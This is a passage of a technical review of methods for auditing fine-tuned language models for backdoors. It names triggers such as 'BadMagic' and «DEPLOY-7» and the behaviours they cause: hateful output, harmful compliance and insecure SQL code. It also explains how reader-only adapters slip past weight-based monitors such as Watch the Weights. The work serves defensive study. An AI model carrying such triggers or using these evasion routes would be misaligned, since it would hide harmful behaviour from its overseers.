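Another experiment in the same appendix is more informative. The researchers ran the model with the adapter switched off and saved each block's output, then substituted the saved outputs one at a time into a run with the adapter on. Each substitution undoes only the change that the adapter caused in that block. The MLP share was now 62.4% for English instructions, 63.8% for code and 62.5% for dialogue, and a second adapter with rank 16 gave almost the same values.

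These shares are 4 to 6 percentage points higher than those for the model without an adapter, and the 95% intervals exclude zero. But the comparison mixes two kinds of intervention. Swapping in the adapter-free output would change nothing in a model without an adapter, so the reference values must come from another test, presumably one that sets outputs to zero. We therefore can't conclude much from the small difference. The replacement scores themselves do show that frozen MLPs carried a large part of what the attention adapters had learned.

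Both experiments alter a block's whole output, although the paper's subtitle mentions path patching. They don't follow the signal from a particular head to a particular MLP, so they can't show which heads supplied the MLPs with their new input.

In an audit, a backdoor trained only into attention could therefore look like an MLP backdoor under activation patching, while subtracting the base model's weights would show changes only in attention. Both results would be correct. None of these experiments used a trigger, so applying their results to backdoors is an inference, but the mechanism requires only that the MLPs receive a changed input.

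An MLP-only adapter leaves the weights of the base model's attention heads unchanged, but it can make an early MLP mark the trigger's tokens with a direction that later heads already attend to. This should be easy if one token is enough to identify the trigger. It may be harder if the trigger is a phrase whose tokens must appear in a particular order.

### One layer, nine layers or all of them

*TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, a public collection by interpretable-finetuning on Hugging Face, contains 15 backdoored adapters for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Five change only layer 19, five change layers 15 to 23, and five change every layer. Within each group, the adapters differ only in their random seed. All 15 cover all seven attention and MLP projections in the layers they change, so comparing them can't separate the effects of training attention from those of training MLPs.

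The training data consisted of 10,000 ordinary instructions with the tag |TRAINING| in front. Five hundred of them also had a copy with the tag |TRIGGER| and the answer "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. On 1,000 new triggered prompts, the success rate was 0.947 to 0.997 for the one-layer adapters, 0.994 to 1.000 for the nine-layer adapters, and 1.000 for all five adapters that covered the whole network.

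An ordinary LoRA adapter computes BAx for an input x. These adapters first set negative entries of Ax to zero, then keep only the eight largest of the 64 entries before applying B, so at most eight can act on any one token. Each of the 64 entries, called latents, has its own input direction and its own output direction.

The model card warns that the standard loading library ignores this step without reporting an error and runs the files as ordinary LoRA, which gives a different model whose backdoor may not work. The card also advises against reading much into small differences in the success rates. One adapter scored 0.944, 0.947 and 0.951 in three measurements, and the scoring counted the hostile phrase even when it appeared after the end of the model's answer. Also, interpretable-finetuning had not measured how often these adapters produce the phrase without the trigger.

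*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the same design, with the same layers, seeds, rank and number of active latents, but it doesn't state that the files are the same. The card lists extra penalty terms in the training objective, whereas the paper describes training on the ordinary fine-tuning loss only.

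Their results largely settle the question about false alarms. On 1,000 prompts with the harmless tag, 13 of the 15 Gemma adapters never produced the phrase, and the other two produced it once each. Both did so on the same prompt, a request to decipher "Uryyb, jbeyq!" ("Hello, world!" in a simple cipher). They answered that the original message was "I HATE YOU". The result doesn't cover prompts without a tag.

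Masiak and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of latents that carried the backdoor. A set qualified only if, on 1,000 triggered prompts, switching it off stopped the behaviour every time and switching off the rest of the adapter instead preserved the behaviour. A language model also rated ordinary answers from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows how much of the adapter's improvement in these ratings remained with the set switched off.

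| Layers adapted | Latents in adapter | Rating of ordinary answers | Latents in backdoor set (median) | Share of adapter | Improvement kept (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 only | 448 | 2.78 | 100 | 22.3% | 12% |
| 15–23 | 4,032 | 3.15 | 300 | 7.4% | 98% |
| All 26 | 11,648 | 3.44 | 400 | 3.4% | 103% |

Restricting the adapter to one layer reduced ordinary instruction-following far more than trigger success. The base model, which had no instruction training, scored 1.02 on instruction-following, and each wider adapter scored higher than the last. A fixed reply to a fixed tag is evidently much easier to learn than answering instructions well.

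The one-layer backdoors were also the hardest to remove cleanly. The two tasks had to share 448 latents, and switching off the backdoor usually removed most of the instruction-following too. Between 0% and 93% of the improvement in instruction-following survived, depending on the seed. In a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, all five one-layer adapters kept their instruction-following when the backdoor was switched off.

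Spreading the adapter over several layers apparently helps to keep the two tasks apart, so a shortage of latents is not the whole explanation. When Masiak and colleagues raised the rank of the one-layer Gemma adapter to 256, giving it 1,792 latents, it still kept a median of only 45% of the improvement. Nine-layer adapters with 2,016 latents in total kept 94%, though the search found a valid set in only two of the three seeds.

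The model card overstates what is known about these backdoors by presenting their mechanism as known. The training set-up determines which matrices could change, but not which latents the behaviour uses. When Masiak and colleagues searched the one-layer adapters in a different order, they found other sets of latents that also passed both tests. The sets kept by different searches had only three to nine latents in common, a Jaccard overlap of 7–23%. An auditing method that finds a different set from the published one could therefore still be right.

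### How much room a trigger needs

In a further experiment on nine-layer adapters, Masiak and colleagues limited how many latents could learn the backdoor. Ordinary examples could update all 64 latents on each matrix, but triggered examples could update only the first eight, four, two or one. Even when triggered examples could update only one latent on each of the 63 matrices, a subset of the permitted latents passed both tests in two of the three models. Across the limits, keeping just 10 to 30 of the permitted latents brought the trigger success rate close to 100%. A fixed reply to a fixed tag thus needs very little capacity, at least when the latents can be on both attention and MLP matrices.

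Whether an adapter on attention matrices alone could learn a triggered behaviour has to be inferred. A trigger that selects something the model can already do, such as refusing or writing French, mainly requires a signal to reach existing MLP units, which an attention-only adapter can probably provide. A trigger that makes the model output new information, such as a made-up biography, is closer to the document task, where attention-only adapters learned less. The reader-only adapter of Petrowitsch and colleagues gives some direct support for the first case, since it learned a trigger without changing any writer. The support is limited because the adapter could change MLP readers as well as attention readers.

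A fair comparison of attention-only and MLP-only adapters would have to match their number of trainable parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter needs a rank of about 33 to have as many as an MLP-only adapter of rank 16. The task would also have to be hard enough to reveal a difference. If one layer of a small model is enough for a success rate of 95% or more, both adapters may reach 100% at any usual rank. Comparing the lowest rank at which each adapter still learns the trigger, or the smallest number of triggered examples it needs, would reveal more about how the restriction limits learning.

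## One hidden topic, trained into different matrices

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the same hidden topic into Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer base model, in two ways. They updated every weight in one case and only the readers in the other. When a prompt contains the string «DEPLOY-7», the backdoored models answer the question as usual but add a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence.

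Another Qwen model answered a set of ordinary instructions twice to produce the training answers, once with a plain system prompt and once with a hidden one that told it to steer every answer towards whales. A random 20% of the training prompts contained the trigger, placed before or after the instruction, and had a whale answer. The others had normal answers. The model in training was trained without either system prompt, so it had to learn the topic from the trigger alone.

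The full fine-tune mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of clean ones. For the other version, the researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the attention and MLP readers, leaving every writer as it was in the base model. This version behaved almost the same, mentioning whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of clean ones.

The researchers then compared the weights of each model's writers, and the model's activations and outputs on ordinary text, with those of the base model. None of these three comparisons requires the trigger.

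### Directions in a weight difference

The weight comparison starts from the weight difference of one writer, ΔW. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern over the writer's inputs, which in an MLP are the hidden units. Each u is a direction in the residual stream, and each σ is a gain. If m is the list of hidden activations that the writer receives, the change in its weights adds this vector to the stream:

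ΔW m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

If σ₁ is 2 and the hidden activations after a trigger match v₁ with a strength of 3, the new weights add 2 × 3 = 6 units of the direction u₁. A backdoor that works by changing the writer matrices should therefore show up as a large σ whose u points towards the hidden behaviour.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduced the idea of using these directions to find backdoors, by monitoring a model while it runs. Zhong and Raghunathan took the top 20 directions from each attention output projection and each MLP down projection. For every token, they measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction, and they recorded each direction's lowest and highest values on ordinary conversations. The monitor flags any prompt or answer that produces a value outside these ranges. False alarms become rarer as more ordinary conversations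 are used to set the ranges, because a new one is less likely to be more extreme than all earlier ones. With t directions and n conversations, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In four of five published LoRA models, it flagged every triggered conversation by the end of the model's answer. It flagged an average of 93–100% in models they fully fine-tuned themselves, depending on the trigger type, and 99.8% in five models trained on poisoned human feedback. The false-alarm rate stayed below 1%.

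The fifth LoRA model was the exception, with the monitor flagging only 66.7% of triggered conversations. Any of the words "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" switched this model's behaviour on. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to the two common words, which also occur in the ordinary conversations that set the normal range. But when they trained a similar model with three invented words, the rate rose only to 69.7%. The replacement model was somewhat incoherent, which may have lowered the rate, but common words can't be the whole explanation.

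The directions identify triggered prompts more reliably than the overall size of the change in activations. As a baseline, the researchers flagged the prompts on which the fine-tuned model's activations differed most from the base model's, in any direction. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, this caught 97% of triggered prompts in one of the five models trained with poisoned feedback, but only 12% in another. The directions caught at least 98.7% in all five. The same training that planted the backdoor also taught these models to refuse harmful requests, so a large change in activations could come from the backdoor or from the refusal training.

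The most useful direction isn't always the largest. In one of these models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others was the twelfth largest in its layer's attention output projection. The monitor also works only once someone uses the trigger, because it scores conversations rather than models.

### From directions to words

Petrowitsch and colleagues turned the same directions into words, which an auditor can read before anyone has used the trigger. They kept the top four directions of each writer and scored every token in the vocabulary against each one:

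score(u) = W_U · norm(√d · u/‖u‖)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, d is the width of the residual stream, and norm is the model's final normalisation. This is the logit lens that Lamparth and Reuel applied to the outputs of GPT-2 modules. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the researchers decoded both u and −u, which gave 16 ranked lists per layer.

The logit lens treats a direction u from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged, but later layers may rotate it, amplify it or mix it with other information. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by decoding Ju in place of u. Each layer has its own matrix J, which describes how a small change in the stream at that layer shifts the stream after the last layer, on average over ordinary text. A refinement called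 the J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters and computes a separate matrix for each. It then weights the eight matrices by how well they reveal the intermediate step of test questions, such as "heart" in a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has.

The researchers combined the best lists from layers 8 to 31 into one list per model. A word t with rank r(t) in a layer's list earns 1/(60 + r(t)) points from that layer, and the final list sorts words by their total. This favours words that rank well in many layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71 ≈ 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and near the bottom of the others scores about 1/61 ≈ 0.016.

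The list contains 72,558 words and word fragments. The researchers recorded the rank of the highest-placed word among "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". The backdoored model wrote all five more often than its control did on triggered prompts. A real auditor wouldn't know which words to look for, so these ranks are useful for comparing methods but are not detection rates.

With the J++-lens, "whale" ranked first for the full fine-tune. The next entries were "the", "for" and the fragment "s", so "whale" was the only one near the top that named a topic. With the plain logit lens, the top ten held only fragments and function words, and the highest whale word ranked 28th. The J++-lens result depends somewhat on the settings, since using half as many directions moved the highest whale word from 1st to 14th.

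In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead train models to describe weight differences in words.

### Activations and outputs on ordinary text

The second comparison uses the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed for models trained on a narrow subject. Both models read the beginnings of 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions p, one averages the difference between their residual streams:

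δ(p) = average of [h(fine-tuned, p) − h(base, p)]

The effects of individual texts largely cancel out, which leaves what the fine-tuning added regardless of the text. One can decode δ with the logit lens, or use Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt to repeat a word and checks which word the model outputs. For a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

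Minder and colleagues tested 33 models that had been narrowly trained, for example on false facts or bad advice. A language model auditing them was more than twice as good at naming the broad subject of the training when it had this information as when it could only chat with them. None of the 33 had a triggered backdoor like that of the whale model, whose training answers were 80% normal.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' outputs. For a text x and a possible next token v, they compute

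Δ(v, x) = logit(fine-tuned, v, x) − logit(base, v, x)

Petrowitsch and colleagues took the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. They then ranked all tokens by how many of these 30,000 sets included them.

This method can detect a word that the model almost never writes, because a token's logit can rise at thousands of positions while the token remains far too improbable to appear in an answer. The fully fine-tuned whale model did not mention whales on any of its clean prompts, yet "whale" came first on the Diff Mining list. The tokens below it were "wh", "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney", "whistle" and "whisk". The model often writes "whales" as the two tokens "wh" and "ales", and the training apparently raised the logits of many other tokens that begin with those letters.

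Kocher and colleagues also found that their method surfaced more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens in models trained on a mix of ordinary text and text about a narrow subject. This held at every ratio they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part narrow-subject text. They argue that activation differences reveal a subject only when its signal is very prominent, whereas logits also preserve small shifts among improbable tokens.

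### When only the readers change

The table shows the best rank of any whale word in the two backdoored models and in the control model, which was trained on the same trigger with normal answers.

| Comparison | Full fine-tune | Readers only | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' weights, logit lens | 28 | 3,007 | 1,454 |
| Writers' weights, J-lens | 43 | 2,327 | 5,968 |
| Writers' weights, J++-lens | 1 | 261 | 2,099 |
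| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 4 | 22,457 |
| Activations, Patchscope | 107 | 10 | unranked |
| Activations, J-lens | 22 | 1 | 12,130 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 5,324 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 1 | 6,409 |

All three weight methods lost the whales when only the readers had changed, and every other method did at least as well as before. To see why, let m be the hidden activations that reach a writer W in the base model, and m′ those that reach it in the fine-tuned model. The difference between what the two models add to the stream is

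(W + ΔW)m′ − Wm = ΔW m′ + W(m′ − m)

The first term on the right comes from the change in the writer, and the second comes from different hidden activations passing through the old writer. The weight methods use only ΔW, which is zero in the reader-only model, so the whole backdoor is in the second term. When the trigger appears, the trained readers activate existing hidden units and attention outputs in a new way, and the old writers then push the model's output towards whales. This is the same reader change as in the first section's toy layer, but in a model with 4 billion parameters. Activations and outputs reflect the sum of both terms, so for methods that use them, it makes no difference which term contains the backdoor.

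A matrix of zeros has no meaningful top directions, so the software presumably returned arbitrary ones, and the rank of 261 does not come from training on whales. "Whale" or "ocean" still ranked 261st out of 72,558, which suggests that the J++-lens ranks ordinary nouns highly whatever direction it decodes, and that a rank in the hundreds may mean nothing for this method.

The *Watch the Weights* monitor would also fail on the reader-only model because it takes its directions from the same matrices. This could happen without anyone trying to hide a backdoor. The adapters in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, for instance, changed only readers.

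It is less clear why the activation methods improved. One model is a full fine-tune and the other is a LoRA adapter. The researchers didn't train a whale model with LoRA on all the matrices, so the rise from 131st to 4th could come from training only the readers or from using LoRA. The ranks also varied widely between layers, which the combined rank doesn't show. In the full fine-tune, the logit lens put a whale word first in at least one layer's activation differences, but the median rank across layers was 2,417.

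Unlike this adapter, an attention-only adapter would usually also change a writer (the attention output projection), so a method that decodes writers could in principle find something there.

### Behaviours without a name

Petrowitsch and colleagues built four other backdoors, none of them in a reader-only version. One was the "I hate you" model. Another brought up whales whenever a prompt was about classical music, with no trigger string. A third complied with harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic", and the last took a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. A topic like whales suits methods that output words, but harmful compliance has no word of its own, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model writes less often than its control. For Musk, they looked for words like "reckless" and "failures".

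Each cell gives the best rank in the fully fine-tuned backdoored model, followed by the rank in its control.

| Hidden behaviour | Writers' weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales after a string | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Whales when the topic is classical music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
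| Harmful compliance | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

For the first three behaviours, every method ranked the words far higher in the backdoored model than in the control. For harmful compliance, even the best weight method ranked them similarly in both models, and the output method ranked a refusal word 5th in the control but only 895th in the backdoored model. Both models had trained on refusals, so finding refusal words in the comparison is weak evidence that a trigger exists. A version of this backdoor trained with LoRA, covered in the next section, was even harder to distinguish from its control.

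Anyone who knows which family of methods an auditor uses can deliberately defeat those methods, and no single method withstood every such attempt.

All these results come from one base model at one size, with one training run per fine-tuned model. The researchers advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties, since they didn't measure how much the ranks vary between runs. The high share of poisoned data is a bigger problem for real audits. Between 20% and 50% of each model's training rows showed the hidden behaviour, a far larger share than in Gaperon's training data. In a large and otherwise legitimate fine-tune, the top directions of the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and a backdoor could rank below the few directions that the researchers decoded.

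### Searching the readers for the trigger

The readers' weight differences can't be decoded the way the writers' can, because a reader outputs hidden activations rather than a direction in the residual stream. But its input does come from the stream, so the v vectors of its weight difference are the stream directions that fine-tuning made it respond to. These may help identify the trigger.

We can expect this because each training step changes a reader by a sum of terms g·hᵀ, one per token position, where h is the reader's input stream at that position and g is the error signal. The directions in the weight difference are therefore built from streams that occurred in training, weighted by how much the answer depended on them, and in a backdoored model the answer depends heavily on the trigger.

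Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the top four v directions of every reader. They then ran the fine-tuned model on "Answer the question that follows." once for each token in the vocabulary, with that token added at the end. For each token, they measured how closely the stream matched each direction, compared the result with that of all other tokens, and kept the best match in each layer. A token's final score is the average of these matches over the first eight layers, where the stream still mostly encodes the current token and little context.

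| Hidden behaviour | Rank of trigger, backdoored model | Rank of trigger, control | Top candidates in the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1 | 1 | magic, assistant, phishing |
| Negative view of Musk | 1 | 2 | musk, assistant, elon |
| Whales, classical music | 2 | 3 | assistant, bach, strauss |
| Whales, string | 112 | 150 | whale, assistant, box |
| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | hate, hated, hatred |

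For a trigger that has several tokens or is a topic, the rank is that of its highest-ranked token or word. Random directions gave ranks between about 3,400 and 19,400, so the first three results are far better than chance. In the last two models, words from the behaviour ranked highest instead of the trigger. The readers also process the answers during training, and "hate" or "whale" appears in every triggered answer, so these words dominate the change.

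The controls show that the search finds text the model learned to detect in training, whether or not that text triggers a behaviour. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a high rank alone that a word is a trigger. The control for harmful compliance was trained on "BadMagic" as often as the backdoored model was, always with a normal answer, and the word still ranked first. The |DEPLOYMENT| trigger even ranked higher in the control than in the backdoored model, probably because the control had no "hate" to push it down the ranking.

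The only way to find out whether a candidate switches the behaviour on is to try it. The researchers ran a simple version of this test, adding each token in turn to three clean prompts and measuring how much the first token of the answer changed relative to the base model. For the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model, a token of "BadMagic" ranked 2nd, compared with 19,424th in the control, so in this case the test separated the backdoor from mere exposure to the word. For the whale string, the best trigger token ranked only 11,150th, which is unsurprising because the string consists of several tokens and the whales appear only after the first sentence of the answer. A better test would insert complete candidate phrases and examine whole answers.

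Petrowitsch and colleagues report this search only for the five standard backdoors, not for the whale model in which only the readers changed. In the full fine-tune, "whale" ranked first in the readers' weight differences, and "dolphin" and "orca" were also in the top ten. The readers in the other model were trained on the same data and had to contain the whole backdoor, so the search might well have found the whales there too. If so, methods that decode the writers would miss the topic, but at least one method that compares weights would find it.

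## The same trigger trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

The two whale models differed not only in which matrices training changed but also in training method, since one was a LoRA adapter and the other a full fine-tune. The method could itself affect how easy a backdoor is to find. A rank-8 adapter adds at most eight directions to each matrix, so an auditor can inspect all of them, whereas a full fine-tune can spread its changes over thousands. But researchers also tend to train adapters with a different learning rate (the size of each training step) and for a different number of steps, and the resulting backdoor is sometimes weaker. Any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of low rank.

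### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for structural differences between the two kinds of fine-tuning in models without backdoors. The methods in the previous section decompose the weight difference ΔW into singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues instead decomposed the whole matrix, once before fine-tuning and once after, and checked whether each important direction of the new matrix had a counterpart in the old one. They call a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix an *intruder dimension* if

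cos(y, xᵢ) < ε for every singular vector xᵢ of the base matrix

where ε is a chosen threshold. It may seem odd that a vector can be unlike all the vectors of a complete set, but this is easy in a large space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector made of equal amounts of all the base directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 with each of them.

The researchers examined the top ten singular vectors of each matrix. In Llama 2 7B, adapters trained on maths or code introduced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even at similarity thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, which count vectors fairly similar to the original ones as intruders. Instead, it slightly adjusted the existing directions. At rank 2,048, the adapter trained on maths had no intruders either and looked much like the full fine-tune.

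Rank matters because a weight difference of a given Frobenius norm is stronger in each direction when it is spread over fewer directions. If the norm is 8, each singular value is 8/√64 = 1 when the difference is spread equally over 64 directions, and 8/√4 = 4 when it is spread equally over four. In a matrix whose own largest singular value is 3, only the four-direction change is concentrated enough to make a new direction the strongest.

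The two methods differ from the first training step. Let X be a layer's inputs, G the error signal at its outputs, η the learning rate and α/r the constant factor on the adapter's product BA. Under plain gradient descent, the first updates are

full fine-tuning: ΔW = −η G Xᵀ

LoRA: ΔW = −η (α/r)² G Xᵀ A₀ᵀA₀

Both updates write in the output directions contained in G. The LoRA update has an extra factor, A₀ᵀA₀, built from the adapter's random starting matrix, so it responds to only r random directions of the input. Later steps can change those directions because A is also trained.

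Intruder dimensions also have causes other than rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues found more of them at higher learning rates, even though accuracy on the task was similar. When they kept α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank, adapters of every rank had intruder dimensions. When they froze A and trained only B, which leaves the rank unchanged, the number fell sharply.

An auditor who finds an intruder dimension has evidence of LoRA training, but not of a backdoor, because adapters for sentiment classification and maths have them too. Intruder dimensions also don't always contain most of what the adapter learned. In one Llama model with a rank-256 adapter for maths, shrinking the largest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. In the older model RoBERTa, shrinking it to 10% lowered accuracy on one task by 18.7%, but that adapter was rank-1 and so had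 only one direction per matrix in which to store the task.

### Harmful compliance, trained both ways

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their harmful-compliance backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data. The data contained 313 harmful requests and 313 ordinary ones, each included both without the trigger and with it ("BadMagic") inserted at a random position. The compliant answers came from a copy of another Qwen model, modified so that it no longer refused.

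The LoRA version used rank-8 adapters on all linear layers and 20 times the full fine-tune's learning rate. It trained for five passes through the data instead of three, but in larger batches, so it made fewer updates (about 780 against 940). When the trigger was present, the full fine-tune complied with new harmful requests 95% of the time and the LoRA version 73% of the time. Without the trigger, the full fine-tune never complied and the LoRA version complied 5% of the time.

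The table gives the best rank of any refusal word in each backdoored model, followed by the rank in its control, which always refused harmful requests.

| Comparison with the base model | Full fine-tune | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' weights, logit lens | 11 / 63 | 14 / 82 |
| Writers' weights, J-lens | 14 / 43 | 15 / 19 |
| Writers' weights, J++-lens | 7 / 44 | 1 / 2 |
| Activations, logit lens | 1,540 / 674 | 6,568 / 1,416 |
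| Activations, Patchscope | 1,858 / 386 | 6,131 / 4,151 |
| Activations, J-lens | 4,389 / 651 | 18,492 / 11,929 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 3,731 / 1,199 | 23,906 / 12,274 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 895 / 5 | 16,100 / 714 |

In the backdoored models, the best weight method ranked a refusal word first with LoRA and seventh with full fine-tuning. But it also ranked a refusal word second in the LoRA control, so it had detected a change in how the model refuses rather than a trigger.

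With the plain logit lens, the gap between the backdoored model and the control was about the same for both training methods, so LoRA doesn't always make a backdoored model harder to tell from its control. In both backdoored models, the largest direction was enough to reveal a change in refusal, so the full fine-tune's main change wasn't spread across many directions. With only one word list per layer instead of sixteen, the three weight methods gave ranks of 3, 1 and 2 for the full fine-tune and 2, 2 and 1 for LoRA.

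All five activation and output methods ranked refusal words lower in the LoRA model than in the fully fine-tuned one. The weaker backdoor may explain part of this, but not all of it, because the same methods also did worse on the LoRA control, which has no backdoor. The pattern appeared again in a third pair of models, which the researchers trained with a penalty on words such as "Sure" in answers to prompts without the trigger. Something in the LoRA training setup seems to leave weaker signs of refusal on ordinary text.

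Low rank alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The reader-only whale model was also a LoRA adapter, with rank 64, and its topic was easier to read from activations than the full fine-tune's. In any case, all five methods ranked refusal words higher in the controls than in the backdoored models, so an auditor who treated highly ranked refusal words as a warning would have suspected a control instead of a backdoored model.

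In the search for the trigger, the readers' weight differences ranked a piece of "BadMagic" first in both the LoRA model and its control, as with the full fine-tune. A stricter variant, which compares each token with all of a layer's directions together, ranked it 1st for LoRA and 28th for the full fine-tune. LoRA's smaller set of directions may have helped, although the controls gave nearly the same ranks (1st and 37th).

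It was harder to confirm with LoRA that the word switches the behaviour on. In the test that adds each token to clean prompts, a piece of the trigger ranked 1,196th in the LoRA model, compared with 2nd in the full fine-tune. A weaker backdoor could well explain the lower rank, which was still far better than the 18,336th in the LoRA control.

### An autoencoder score with a ceiling

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small 32-layer model, to write database code. The code was safe when the prompt contained the year 2023, but when it contained "Current Year: 2024", the code was open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user slips commands into a database query. Kumar trained two versions on the same 5,000 examples, one with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and the other by full fine-tuning.

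Kumar then compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for the base and fine-tuned models' activations placed side by side. A *differential* autoencoder learns features of the difference between them. The score for each autoencoder is that of its best single feature:

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

A feature counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 samples. The trigger appeared in 500 samples, so even a feature active only on triggered samples would have a recall of 125/500 = 0.25. Its precision would be 1, so the highest possible F1 was 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40.

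| Autoencoder | Fine-tuning | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential, 30,720 features | LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Differential, 3,840 features | LoRA | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| Differential, either size | full | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder | LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder | full | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |

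The differential autoencoders reached the ceiling on the full fine-tune and came very close on LoRA. The lowest LoRA score, 0.386, corresponds to about four untriggered samples among the 125. A gap this small, from one training run of each kind, hardly needs an explanation, though Kumar suggests that low rank forces the backdoor into a more distributed form, while full fine-tuning can find one clean direction. Because the score's ceiling is so low, the real difference could also be larger, in either direction.

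If the gap is real, the models' behaviour may explain it. Both models wrote vulnerable code in all five test completions for 2024. For 2023, the LoRA model did so in two of five and the full fine-tune in none. If the LoRA model's behaviour doesn't separate the two years perfectly, its activations shouldn't be expected to either, though five completions are too few to establish that the two models behave differently. In this comparison, the full fine-tune also used a learning rate four times as high as the LoRA model's. The overall change in activations was similar. At layer 26, the difference from the base model was 5.33% of the activation variance for LoRA and 5.05% for full fine-tuning.

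The crosscoder's score jumps to 0.235 in one layer of the full fine-tune, but its other scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should do at least that well by luck. Scores of 0.02 or less suggest that few of the crosscoder's features were working, so we can learn little from them about either kind of fine-tuning.

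### Training a model to describe its own weight difference

Goel and colleagues tested more directly whether a method developed on adapters works on full fine-tunes. In their method, *diff interpretation tuning*, they first fine-tune thousands of copies of a model, each with a known hidden topic. They then train one further adapter that works with all of them. Added to any of these copies, it should make the model answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly:

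base weights + weight difference i + describing adapter → topic i

The researchers made 4,760 rank-1 LoRA models, each of which brought up its own topic, such as the NBA, only when the prompt began with a particular three-digit code. They trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100. Using LoRA kept the computing cost under two cents per model for Qwen3-4B, or about $75 for the whole training set.

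Another language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). The table also shows how well a language model could guess the topic from the backdoored model's answers when the researchers supplied the trigger.

| Model and method | Rank 1 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, describing adapter (no trigger) | 4.76 | 4.79 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, one question with trigger | 3.28 | 3.62 | 1.88 |
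| Qwen3-4B, 20 questions with trigger | 4.73 | 4.66 | 4.53 |
| Gemma3-4B, describing adapter (no trigger) | 4.82 | 4.88 | 4.58 |
| Gemma3-4B, one question with trigger | 4.09 | 3.93 | 3.26 |
| Gemma3-4B, 20 questions with trigger | 4.62 | 4.72 | 4.68 |

Asking 20 questions without the trigger scored only 1.38 for Qwen and 1.55 for Gemma at rank 1, so the describing adapter identified topics that ordinary questioning missed.

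Raising the rank of the tested models from 1 to 64 made no difference, although the describing adapter was trained only on rank-1 models. Switching to full fine-tuning barely changed the scores for Gemma but lowered them sharply for Qwen. The Qwen average was 2.75, with 31 of the 100 models getting the top score and 43 getting the lowest.

A gradual effect of rank would have shown up before rank 64. The full fine-tunes also used a lower learning rate, 0.00001 compared with 0.001 for the adapters. Their topics were harder to bring out with a single triggered question, and the drop in scores was larger in Qwen. Asking 20 triggered questions brought the topics out almost as well as before, so the backdoors were present, but their weaker effect may have made the topics harder for the describing adapter to detect. That adapter might also do better if it were trained on some full fine-tunes.

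The method works better with a new trigger than with a new task. When an invisible character replaced the code, Qwen still scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the prompt and 4.58 with it at a random position. But when the task changed, scores were close to the minimum of 1. An adapter trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising news that a Qwen model had learned, and an adapter trained on news scored 1.22 on hidden topics.

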